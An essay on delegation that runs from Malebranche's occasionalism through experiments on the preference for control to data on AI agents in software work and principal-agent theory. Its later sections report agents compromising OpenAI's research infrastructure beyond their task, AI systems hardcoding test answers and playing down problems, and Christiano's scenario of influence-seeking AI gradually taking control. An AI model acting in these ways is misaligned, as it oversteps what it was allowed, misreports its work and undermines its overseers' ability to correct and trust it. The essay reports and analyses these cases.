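Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher, defended the view that Aquinas had rejected. In *The Search after Truth* (1674–75) he argued that God is the only true cause. When one ball strikes another, the collision is merely the occasion on which God moves the second ball. This position is called occasionalism, and Malebranche had several arguments for it:

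- A true cause has a necessary connection with its effect. One can imagine a collision without any movement afterwards, but it is a contradiction for an all-powerful being to will something that doesn't happen.
- To cause something, one must know how to bring it about. People move their arms without knowing which nerves to use, so they don't really move them.
- God keeps a ball in existence by creating it anew at every moment. He has to create it in some particular place, which leaves nothing for another ball to do.

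Malebranche also thought that belief in the powers of creatures led people to worship them. In his view, God could not give creatures such powers, because that would make them gods. God acts through regular occasions because governing the world by a few simple laws is wiser than deciding each event separately. A creature is like a child with a toy steering wheel whose father turns the car whenever the child turns the toy. The child's movements affect where the car goes, but the father does all the driving. Malebranche's God never delegates, and no creature can have the power to cause things, which Aquinas thought God wanted to share.

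Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied in *On Nature Itself* (1698) that things with no active force of their own would not be separate things at all, but passing states of God. This was Spinoza's conclusion, which Malebranche wanted to avoid. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume applied Malebranche's first argument to God. People understand how a divine mind produces its effects no better than they understand how one ball moves another, so their ignorance is no reason to deny power to the ball and grant it to God. Malebranche could answer that "all-powerful" means that whatever God wills will happen. That definition makes the connection between God's will and its effects necessary, but it does not show that only necessary connections are causes. Hume added that it takes more power to delegate some power to creatures than to produce everything by direct will.

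The argument from knowledge works only if every cause must have a mind. Anyone who believes that fire burns wood already denies this, since fire has no mind. The argument from continuous creation is harder to answer. Aquinas's followers say that God and the creature together produce the whole effect, as a carpenter and his saw together make the whole cut. Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, a fourteenth-century theologian, objected that if God produces the whole effect directly, the creature has nothing to add. He concluded that God gives creatures their existence and powers, and that they then act by themselves. His view leaves the most room for delegation, but it gives God a less direct role in events than most theologians wanted.

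### What remains for people to do

Even if creatures really act, someone may doubt that their acting has value beyond its results. One test is whether the principal would be just as satisfied if the result appeared by magic.

Most reasons for letting pupils do exercises fail the test. A teacher who could give her pupils a complete understanding of geometry overnight would have little reason to keep setting problems. She might still want them to work out a proof themselves, just as people do crosswords whose solutions they could look up. Likewise, if the father in the first section could give his daughter the skill to put up shelves, his only remaining reason to ask her would be that he wanted the shelf to be her work.

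Raising children is a clearer case of a capable overseer having reason to delegate. Parents who knew which friends, career and partner would suit their daughter best could still want her to choose, because a life someone else chose for her would be less her own. This is no reason to let a toddler run into the road, since a child who is killed can make no more choices. It is also no reason to let a daughter choose for other people, whose lives are their own.

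John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), applies a similar test to politics by imagining a good despot who sees everything. He objects that the people would become passive and lose interest in anything beyond their private affairs. A ruler with unlimited power could prevent that by giving them energetic characters, but they still wouldn't govern themselves. This is no loss if only the quality of the laws matters, but people who value self-government for its own sake will think that the ruler should hand over some decisions, including some that the people will get wrong. Holding elections and secretly replacing every bad decision with a better one wouldn't be enough, because the people would then only seem to govern.

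## Whether people delegate when it pays

The museum director in the previous section earned more when she gave her curator the final say. To test whether real people would do the same, economists design games, calculate the most profitable choice in advance, and compare it with what the players do.

### Keeping the final say

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game. Across all versions, 504 people took part, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent look at 36 cards. One lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one pays the principal 40, another pays the agent 40, and 33 pay nothing. The principal starts with the final say over which card to pick and can give it to the agent. Each player then chooses a probability of learning what all the cards are, which costs 25 points times the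 square of that probability. The player without the final say recommends a card, and the other player picks one.

Whether the principal should delegate depends mainly on what she gets from the agent's favourite card. Each principal played ten rounds of one version, with a randomly chosen partner each round.

| Her pay from his favourite | His pay from hers | More profitable for her | Rounds in which she delegated | Her earnings if she kept control | Her earnings if she delegated |
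|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

When keeping control paid, principals usually kept it. When delegating paid, they still kept control in about 60% of rounds.

The principals were not too pessimistic about their agents. Fehr and colleagues asked them how hard they expected the agent to search with and without the final say. By the principals' own answers, 92% of the decisions to keep control in the bottom row cost them money. Even if they had planned not to search after delegating, 75% of those decisions would have been unprofitable. Practice helped somewhat. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating, principals delegated in 56.5% of the last 25 rounds.

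Fehr and colleagues think that principals dislike having an agent overrule them. A principal who delegates gets 35 points when the agent picks his own favourite, whether or not she had found hers. Yet principals who had found their favourite and saw the agent choose his own were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found nothing. Principals also delegated more often in a version where they could learn nothing after delegating, although delegation was less profitable there. Regret would explain both results, because a principal who has found her favourite knows she could have had 40 points.

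Keeping control also reduced earnings by more than the model predicts. In the bottom row, the predicted loss is 2.3 points per round, but the actual difference was 8.2. One reason is that 30% to 50% of players without the final say, depending on the version, did not search at all. Buying a 5% chance of learning the cards would have cost an agent only 0.06 points and earned him roughly ten times as much. A principal who keeps the final say may therefore get less help than a purely financial calculation suggests.

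### Putting a price on control

A principal in the card game might also keep control because she dislikes risk, or because she resents an agent who earns more than she does. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) designed an experiment to separate these motives from the wish to make the decision oneself, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

In one of the ten games, the player who holds the decision right chooses between two projects and pays for the effort put into the chosen one. If the project succeeds, that player gets 220 points and the other gets 190. If it fails, both get 100. An effort of 60 gives a 60% chance of success and costs 36 points. The principal states the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, without knowing what he has chosen, and hands over the decision only if he meets that minimum.

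If she cares only about her average earnings and does the task herself, her best effort is 60, which earns her 100 + 0.6 × 120 − 36 = 136 points. An agent who chooses an effort of 40 earns her the same amount, 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 136, because the points for effort are deducted from his earnings instead of hers. She should therefore accept any agent who chooses an effort of 40 or more. If she accepts only agents who choose at least 50, she turns away an agent who would choose 45 and earn her 140.5 points.

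She may insist on 50 because of her attitude to risk. To test this, Bartling and colleagues showed her two lotteries later in the session, without telling her where they came from. One had the payoffs she faced when she did the work herself, and the other had those she faced with an agent who only just met her minimum. For each lottery, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead.

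Each principal set the minimum at the point where she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up, so if she didn't care who decided, she would value her own lottery and the agent's equally. On average, the 69 principals valued the agent's lottery 16.7% more than their own, which means they required that much extra to give up the decision. Most principals (83%) valued the agent's lottery more.

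The extra amount about doubled when Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, so it is not just a small fixed sum. It was also larger when the players' interests were more closely aligned, which suggests principals were not paying to win a conflict. The experiment can't show whether principals liked making the decision or disliked being subject to someone else's.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, studied a simpler kind of control, in which nobody makes a decision for anyone else. Participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, looked briefly at quiz questions that they or a partner would later answer, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. They then repeatedly chose whether to win $20 if they answered one of their own questions correctly or if their partner answered one of his.

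The 86 participants in the main experiment could have expected to earn the most by betting on themselves half the time, but they did so 59.9% of the time. They were overconfident, and if their estimates had been correct, the best rate would have been 56.3%. Overconfidence therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the excess, and a preference for relying on themselves accounts for the rest.

On average, participants were willing to give up between $0.62 and $1.19 per bet to rely on themselves, or 8% to 15% of what a bet earned. But by the more cautious of two methods, 45 of the 69 participants whose choices were consistent enough to analyse would give up nothing, 18 would pay to rely on themselves, and 6 would pay to rely on the partner. When their two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, participants almost always took the better bet.

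### Handing over the wrong cases

Even people who are willing to delegate can do it badly. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, tested this in 2018 with 449 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Each worker labeled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each photograph and earning 5 cents per correct answer.

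Some workers could delegate any photograph to GoogLeNet, an image classifier that was among the best at the time. They knew its overall accuracy, but not how it would do on a particular photograph. In another condition, the classifier delegated to people. It scored its confidence in each possible answer and gave people every photograph for which its highest score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

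| Who labelled the photographs | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87% |
| Perfect delegation in either direction | 90% |

The small gain for people who could delegate may be due to chance. Delegating everything would have earned them $4.35, compared with an average of $4.20 before a possible bonus, and spared them most of an hour's work. Some may have felt that they were being paid to look at the photographs themselves.

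Perfect delegation would have raised people's accuracy by 18 percentage points, but their actual delegation raised it by about 2. The classifier's delegation raised its accuracy by 10 points out of a possible 13. The journal version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, also reports that performance improved only when the AI delegated to people.

The workers delegated sensibly when the photographs were fairly easy. They delegated about 2% of those that everyone could label and about 18% of those that 70% of people could label. But among harder photographs, the share they delegated stayed at about 18%, whether 60% of people could label them or only 20%. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, the ability to tell what they know from what they don't.

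The next experiment tested whether a better rule for delegating would help. Another 453 workers rated how certain they were about each photograph, from 1 to 4. The ratings were somewhat informative. Among workers who delegated as they liked, the answers they gave on their own were right 43%, 52%, 68% and 87% of the time at ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second group received advice to delegate every photograph they rated below 4, and for a third group the software did this automatically.

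Workers who got the advice delegated much more, so they were not simply unwilling to use the AI. But accuracy was only 1.9 points higher with the advice and 2.7 points higher with the automatic rule. Only the second difference was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better than the classifier alone.

Poor self-knowledge may not be the whole explanation. If people kept only the photographs they felt sure about, and the combined result was still no better than the classifier's alone, the classifier must have been right about those photographs nearly as often as they were. A principal who knows she is good at a case still doesn't know whether the agent is bad at it. The classifier could identify the cases where it was likely to fail, which were also the cases where someone else could help most.

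The classifier's measured success relied partly on a calculation. People in that condition labelled all 100 photographs, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used. If they had received only the hard photographs, they might have become tired or careless.

If the AI were much better and labeled 97% of the photographs correctly, a worker could delegate all of them without knowing anything about her own ability. Even choosing perfectly which ones to delegate could add only 3 percentage points of accuracy. But keeping some because she likes being in control would lower her accuracy more than before, since the AI would have labeled them better.

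An AI that delegates to people still needs a reliable estimate of when it is likely to be wrong. GoogLeNet's average confidence was 76.9%, close to its accuracy of 77%. An agent that writes a long report may have no tested confidence score for each of its claims. AI principals can also need advice about what to delegate, as GPT-6.1-Sol did in Gu and Lin's coding experiment.

### A mistake or a preference

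A principal who keeps a task because she overestimates herself is making a mistake, and would want someone to correct it. One who knows what it costs and still wants to decide for herself may be perfectly rational. Her preference can go into the condition for delegating as an extra amount $k$ that delegation has to make up for:

$$V_a - w\,t_{\text{over}} - c - L \;>\; V_p - w\,t_{\text{do}} + k$$

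The translator in the first section gets €500 from doing her own tax return and €590 from delegating it. If she wants 16.7% more before she will give up control, $k$ is about €84, and she still delegates. If the bookkeeper raises his fee by €10, she does the return herself and gives up €80. This is rational if control of her accounts is worth that much to her.

One way to tell a preference from a mistake is to show people what a choice costs them in expected earnings and see whether they still make it. In the main quiz experiment, participants could see their own estimates when they chose, and they bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. Another 22 people, who chose without making any estimates, did so 64.9% of the time. The 2014 version of *The Control Premium* also reports 64.9%, compared with 56.4% for people who only wanted to maximise their expected earnings.

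Owens and colleagues think that seeing the numbers made people reluctant to express their preference for control. It may also have corrected some hasty judgements, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But people who saw the numbers still showed the preference, so mistakes about the odds can't fully explain it.

The 50-round card game also suggests that some people have a lasting preference for keeping control. Fehr and colleagues divided the principals into those who mostly kept control and those who mostly delegated. In the second half of the game, the first group delegated only 11% of the time, although they had had many rounds to learn what delegating would earn them.

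Regret is harder to classify. The discomfort is real, but a principal can avoid much of it by not finding out what she missed. In the card game, the most common choice among principals who had delegated was not to search at all. Not searching protects a principal from regret, but it means she can't help when the agent finds nothing.

Even a rational preference for control can be a problem if it leaves someone else worse off. In the bottom row of the card-game table, agents earned 15.9 points when the principal kept control and 18.1 when she delegated. The two players together earned 30% more with delegation. Similarly, a manager who enjoys making decisions may keep work that her staff would do better. Her employer then bears an agency cost, because she is the employer's agent as well as her staff's principal.

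A principal may be able to satisfy this preference and still delegate most of the task. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 experiment in which people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted much better than they did, unless they could slightly change its predictions. Allowing small changes can be worthwhile even if they reduce accuracy, because it keeps the principal willing to delegate. The preference also depends on the decision, since people readily delegated an unfair choice when doing so let them escape punishment.

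### What short experiments leave out

These experiments largely leave out the most common reason for delegating, which is that the principal has something better to do. Students in a laboratory stay until the session ends whether or not they delegate. Someone who enjoys control enough to give up a few points for it might quickly let it go if keeping it took up every evening. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often busy people refuse to delegate.

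The experiments also leave out good reasons to keep a task. Principals did not have to brief agents or check their work, and the worst an agent could do was reduce the principal's payment. In a real organisation, an agent might lose an important client or expose private records, and a manager who holds on to decisions may be guarding against a disaster she has seen before. If she does the same in a card game, where no such disaster is possible, she may be following a habit that works well elsewhere.

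The stakes were also small. The best result in the game described above paid about 13 Swiss francs, or about 26 when Bartling and colleagues doubled the payoffs. The preference for control grew in proportion to the payoffs over that range, but this doesn't show what a founder would give up to keep control of her company. She might care much more about a business she has built than about a project on a screen, or she might be unable to afford to give up the same percentage.

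On a long project, a principal can also start an agent on small tasks, give him more authority if he does well, and take it back if he does badly. In the card game, players could not take back control within a round, and their partners were strangers. A principal who expects to work with the same agent for years has more to gain from testing him, and the agent has more reason to earn her trust.

However, ordinary work often gives worse feedback than the card game. A manager who always writes the budget herself never sees what her deputy would have produced. If the work consists of many similar cases, she can find out how much she loses by keeping it if she delegates a random sample and compares the results, including the time she spent on each case.

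## Handing work to AI systems today

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares the work of AI agents and skilled professionals by giving both the same set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

### How long a task an agent can do

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR pays people to attempt most of the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs the agent six times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

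*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

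A 50% chance of success may sound too low for delegation to be worthwhile, but that depends on the cost of checking. Suppose checking takes a share $r$ of the time the task would take, and the principal redoes the task herself if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, delegating a task of $t$ hours saves her

$$t\,(p - r)$$

hours on average. The table uses invented success rates and assumes that checking takes a quarter of the time.

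| Length of task | Agent succeeds | Checking | Redoing, on average | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 0.25 hours | 0.1 hours | 0.65 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 24 hours | 20% | 6 hours | 19.2 hours | −1.2 hours |

The agent saves her the most time on the eight-hour task, although it fails half the time. But the calculation assumes that she notices every failure. If she missed a quarter of them, she would spend less time redoing work and save 3 hours per task on average, but one task in eight would contain an unnoticed failure. Delegating would then be worthwhile only if each unnoticed failure took up less than 24 hours of her time.

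METR's tasks also make delegation look easier than it usually is. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score most of the results, so the principal would spend almost no time on briefing or checking. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. The human times come from people new to the project. An employee who knows the code may need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task, and would then save less time by delegating it.

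In one respect, the horizon understates how useful a model can be. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A principal who learns which tasks the model reliably completes can delegate those and get a success rate well above 50%.

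### What agents cost and how often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

Whether the agents are worth their price depends on what the researchers' time is worth. If a researcher's day is worth $2,000, then $600 of agents has to raise what she gets done in a day by at least 30%, and $7,000 has to add the equivalent of three and a half days' work. OpenAI doesn't pay its own prices, but it could use the chips for other work. When it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the training work it tracked fell by 59% in a week. Other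 models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

The agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but they still needed a lot of help. Over the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI system judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The figures don't show how long the interventions took. A person might correct an agent with a single sentence, but they have to notice that it has gone wrong and remember enough about the task to correct it.

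This limits how many agents one person can direct, just as questions from workers limit the size of an expert's team. If each agent needs its overseer once every two hours, and she needs 15 minutes to understand the problem and answer, she can direct at most eight. That would leave her no time to decide what they should work on next. People at OpenAI still make those decisions themselves, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote.

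### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

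Researchers compared the output of each developer at a company before and after the developer started using AI. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started, and the gain grew as they used AI more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output by about 46% by the end of the period studied. The total increase was larger, but some of it may have had other causes. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

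The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times. The table shows the change for every 100 pull requests at the earlier volume, calculated from He and colleagues' percentages.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote comments | 39 | about 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50 | about 150 |
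| No person reviewed it | 11 | about 100 |

Each reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before. Most of the additional pull requests got either an approval without comment or no human review. Automated reviewers went from checking about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. Earlier tests of language models suggest that an automated reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

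Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company may previously have reviewed more than it needed to, or the code may have faults that take longer to appear or that these measures do not capture, such as being hard to maintain. He and colleagues take their figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out that quality suffered.

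The company was also a favourable case for AI, because its developers could spend without limit on it and had many new programs to work on. In code from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

Public projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI software from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI had a formal review by another person. Among people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they may always have worked with less supervision.

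Automated review may not save people time either. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) thought automated review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. StrongDM, a company mentioned in the study, forbids people to review its agents' code.

### More code than software

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. With the most autonomous tools, developers saved 180% more changes. According to MIT Sloan, they started 50% more projects and released 30% more software. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases.

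Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI substitutes for the human work that remains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI could not replace human effort at all. A simple formula shows what such a number implies. Let $C$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human work of choosing, reviewing and releasing it, and $Y$ the software that comes out, with each equal to 1 before AI. If code and human work have equal weight, which is an assumption made only for illustration, then

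$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where an elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent of −3. Raising $C$ by 180% raises $Y$ by only 24%. Doubling the code again would add about 1%, while 10% more human work would add more than 9%. A principal in this position gains little from a faster agent and a lot from an extra hour of her own attention.

The extra software may not be worth much. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total app use. Use could rise as people discover the good new apps, but so far the agents have saved time on a step that was not the bottleneck.

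For some developers, delegating coding to AI did not save time. In METR's trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, while in other experiments people finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. He and his colleagues suggest that the age of the code explains part of the difference, because someone who knows a large, old program well can change it quickly herself but would have to explain a lot to an agent first. They also suggest that short studies miss the gains that come with months of practice. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but explaining a familiar program to an agent can still take longer than changing it oneself.

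### Agents that went beyond their task

So far the losses have come from errors and missing checks, but agents can also do things nobody asked for. By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had discovered that agents had compromised the infrastructure it uses for research.

That day it shut down a service it used for training, and later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, in response to what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named for a company that hosts AI models and data.

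OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the agents' task was. But even if they were only trying to do it well, they were misaligned in Tallinn and Ngo's sense, because nobody wanted them to do it by compromising the company's systems. A manager who gets a bonus for sales may likewise chase sales that lose money, but he usually knows he would go to prison for breaking into the auditor's office.

OpenAI tightened its restrictions only after the discovery. Doing so earlier is hard because a company can close a route into its systems only if it knows the route is open, just as Alice could block a bad box only if she recognised it. Blocking everything by default and opening only the routes a task needs is safer, but it also stops agents from finding useful solutions that nobody expected.

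An agent that goes beyond its task can also harm people who had no say in the decision to delegate. The condition for delegating leaves out this harm, because $L$ includes only the principal's own losses. Suppose an agent saves its principal €1,000 a month but has a 1% chance each month of doing €500,000 of damage to someone else. The expected damage is €5,000 a month, but if the principal would have to pay only a tenth of it, its own expected loss is €500 and delegating looks profitable. The principal will delegate too much and restrict the agent too little unless it has to pay for more of the harm or cares about it for other reasons.

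### What a careful delegator has to do

In the framework that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a delegator should decide how it will check the result before the agent starts work. If it can't check a task precisely, it should split the task into smaller parts until it can check each one. Someone who wants a market report, for example, could ask separately for the sales figures, the calculations and a quotation to support each claim. They would still have to judge whether the parts together support a sensible recommendation, because the separate checks don't cover that.

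The delegator also has to decide what the agent may access. For routine work that is easy to undo, Tomašev and colleagues would give trusted agents standing permission. For work in a hospital or on a power grid, an agent would get access only during the task, and sometimes only after a person had approved it. An agent that delegates part of its task would pass on only the permissions that part needs. If an agent behaved suspiciously, the system would automatically withdraw its permissions and those of every agent working under it.

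During the task, the delegator should watch how the agent works as well as what it delivers, and be ready to replace it. The agent should therefore save its progress regularly so that another can take over. If a failure is easy to undo, the system can automatically hand the task to another agent. If not, the work should stop or go to a person.

The difficult part is deciding how often to involve that person. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests for approval stop reading them. An overseer with an hour a day can spend ten minutes on each of 6 requests, but only one minute on each of 60. Tomašev and colleagues want routine steps to go through without interruption and unusual or uncertain ones to require a written justification. That works only if the system can identify the unusual steps, and an agent that misunderstands its task may fail to do so.

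Tomašev and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it. They point out that widely used standards for connecting agents lack much of what the framework needs. MCP, a standard for giving agents access to tools, can't by itself limit an agent to reading a file without changing it. A2A, a standard agents use to work with each other, lets an agent declare a task complete without proof.

### What does not carry over from human agents

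Some of the incentives that work on human agents have no close equivalent for AI agents. An employer can influence an employee through pay because the employee wants the money, but an AI agent has no wage to lose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before they start and forfeit it if their work is bad. But the money would come from the company running the agent. The deposit would give that company a reason to supply a better agent, but the agent itself would still behave as its developer had trained it to.

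Reputation also works differently for AI agents. A bookkeeper who cheats one client risks losing the others, so his good record is also a reason for him to stay honest. An AI agent's record is mainly evidence of how it will perform. That evidence can be very good, because an overseer can learn about every copy of a model from a thousand runs of it, but can learn little about other clerks from one clerk's record. However, the developer may replace the model with a new version that has no record. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, and that one operator can create many false identities to manipulate ratings.

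An AI agent has no money of its own to pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. In a chain where A delegates to B and B to C, Tomašev and colleagues would make B liable to A for everything C does, and let B recover the loss from C. In long chains, they would require certain agents either to accept full liability for everything below them or to stop and ask the person who gave the original order. An agent can take on liability only if somebody backs it with money, so in practice this rule determines which company insures the user.

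An organisation that uses an AI system may have little control over it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the term stacked delegation for handing judgement to a system whose limits a vendor has set. The organisation can change the instructions it gives the system, but not the vendor's training. In experiments on business decisions, Park found that a version of Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation after such training, even when circumstances justified it. The organisation's managers remain responsible for decisions that follow these recommendations. The vendor's limits can also protect others from the managers, for instance when a system refuses to help them cheat. Park notes that tighter limits on harmful recommendations also rule out some legitimate ones.

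Someone can also be held responsible without having had any real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting an expert in the chain just to take the blame. A developer who has to approve forty pull requests in an afternoon is close to that position. If one of the requests causes a failure, her name is on the approval, although her employer decided how little time she had. The laboratory experiments on blame suggest that people would hold her responsible because she made the last choice.

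Finally, a human employee who spent his days breaking into his employer's systems would fall behind on his work, and someone would notice. AI agents can do more before anyone notices, because they work faster and many can work at once. OpenAI's agents already run for about three hours for every hour that its researchers work, so the researchers could not watch all of them even if they did nothing else. The delegator has to set limits before the work starts, because there may be no time to set them afterwards.

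### Keeping the skill to check

A person who delegates a task for years may lose the ability to judge it. Tomašev and colleagues relate this to an old problem with automation, in which machines take over the routine cases and leave people to handle the rare and difficult ones without recent practice. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that long reliance on AI can weaken developers' ability to evaluate and debug code. But Tomašev and colleagues did not measure any loss of skill, and the company that He and colleagues studied had used AI heavily for less than a year, which may be too short for such a loss to appear. It remains uncertain which skills fade and how fast.

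Even a moderate loss of skill could matter, and it could make delegation harder to reverse. The translator in the first section was left with €590 when she delegated her tax return and €500 when she did it herself. Suppose that after some years without practice, she needs 4 hours instead of 2 to give instructions and check the work as well as she used to, and 14 hours instead of 10 to do the return herself. Delegating now leaves her with €490, and doing it herself leaves her with €300. She ends up with less than the €500 she had before she delegated, but the advantage of delegating has grown from €90 to €190.

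Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI system would otherwise do. If the translator did her own return every third year, it would cost her €90 each time, or €30 a year on average. This would be worth it if it kept her checking time at 2 hours, which saves her €100 a year. She would also learn what the bookkeeper tends to miss. For work that people no longer do themselves, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that experts write down their reasons, or what they think could go wrong, with each judgement. This keeps them thinking about the work but takes more of their time.

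Beginners have a different problem, because they have no skill to preserve. Junior programmers and lawyers learn from simple tasks, which are also the easiest to give to an AI system. Tomašev and colleagues propose reserving for each beginner the tasks just beyond their current ability, with AI help that gradually decreases. An employer who does this pays for slower work now and gets a capable reviewer years later, unless the reviewer leaves for a competitor that didn't pay for training. Each firm may therefore prefer to leave the training to others, even if all of them will need people who can check the work.

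## When the agent is more capable than its overseer

Training can keep people able to check work that people used to do, but it helps much less once an AI system does work that no person could have done. If the system designs a drug or plans a military campaign better than any human expert, $V_a$ is far above $V_p$, and the principal has more reason than before to delegate. But she can no longer find its mistakes by comparing its work with what she would have done, and she may not notice if it pursues something she doesn't want.

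### Whether cleverer agents are worse agents

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the losses from delegating are usually modest. When the principal can't see everything agents know and do, they can earn more than they need to be paid, and economists call this extra income agency rents. Hanson expects rents and other agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so a principal who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much and still comes out ahead. Researchers have found that hidden actions, noisy results and agents who coordinate all make delegation harder, but they have not found that cleverer agents do. Most of their models already assume agents who reason perfectly. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king who needs ministers, where it is far from obvious that more capable ministers would leave the boy worse off.

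Hanson was responding to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which describes how people could gradually lose control to AI systems. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn by testing which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would give him the kind of society he wants. A police force could likewise improve its crime figures by discouraging complaints instead of preventing crime. Christiano also worries that training will produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would perform well in training because doing so is a good way to gain influence, so selecting the best performers would not remove it.

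There is already evidence for the part about measurement. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, reports in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that current systems routinely do things nobody intended to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program or playing down problems. This behaviour doesn't show that the systems want influence beyond the task.

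In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large agency rents. He said ordinary rents are enough if AI systems keep them and use them later. Suppose all wealth grows by 10% a year, and each year AI agents take 2% of what people own and invest it at the same rate. After 35 years, people are almost 14 times richer but own slightly less than half of everything. This outcome would fit both Hanson's claim that people gain from delegating and Christiano's claim that they lose much of their influence. However, a system that runs for an hour and then stops can't save anything unless it can pass money or computing power to another system.

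Economic models measure the size of the rents but not what agents do with them. For example, a model of how hard an employee works does not cover the possibility that he spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer.

Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They asked several specialists and found only two papers. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson cite an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine that has to reverse ocean acidification finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A principal who knew about the catalyst would forbid it. If a model assumes that she doesn't know, the disaster follows from the assumption, and the model can't show how likely such ignorance is.

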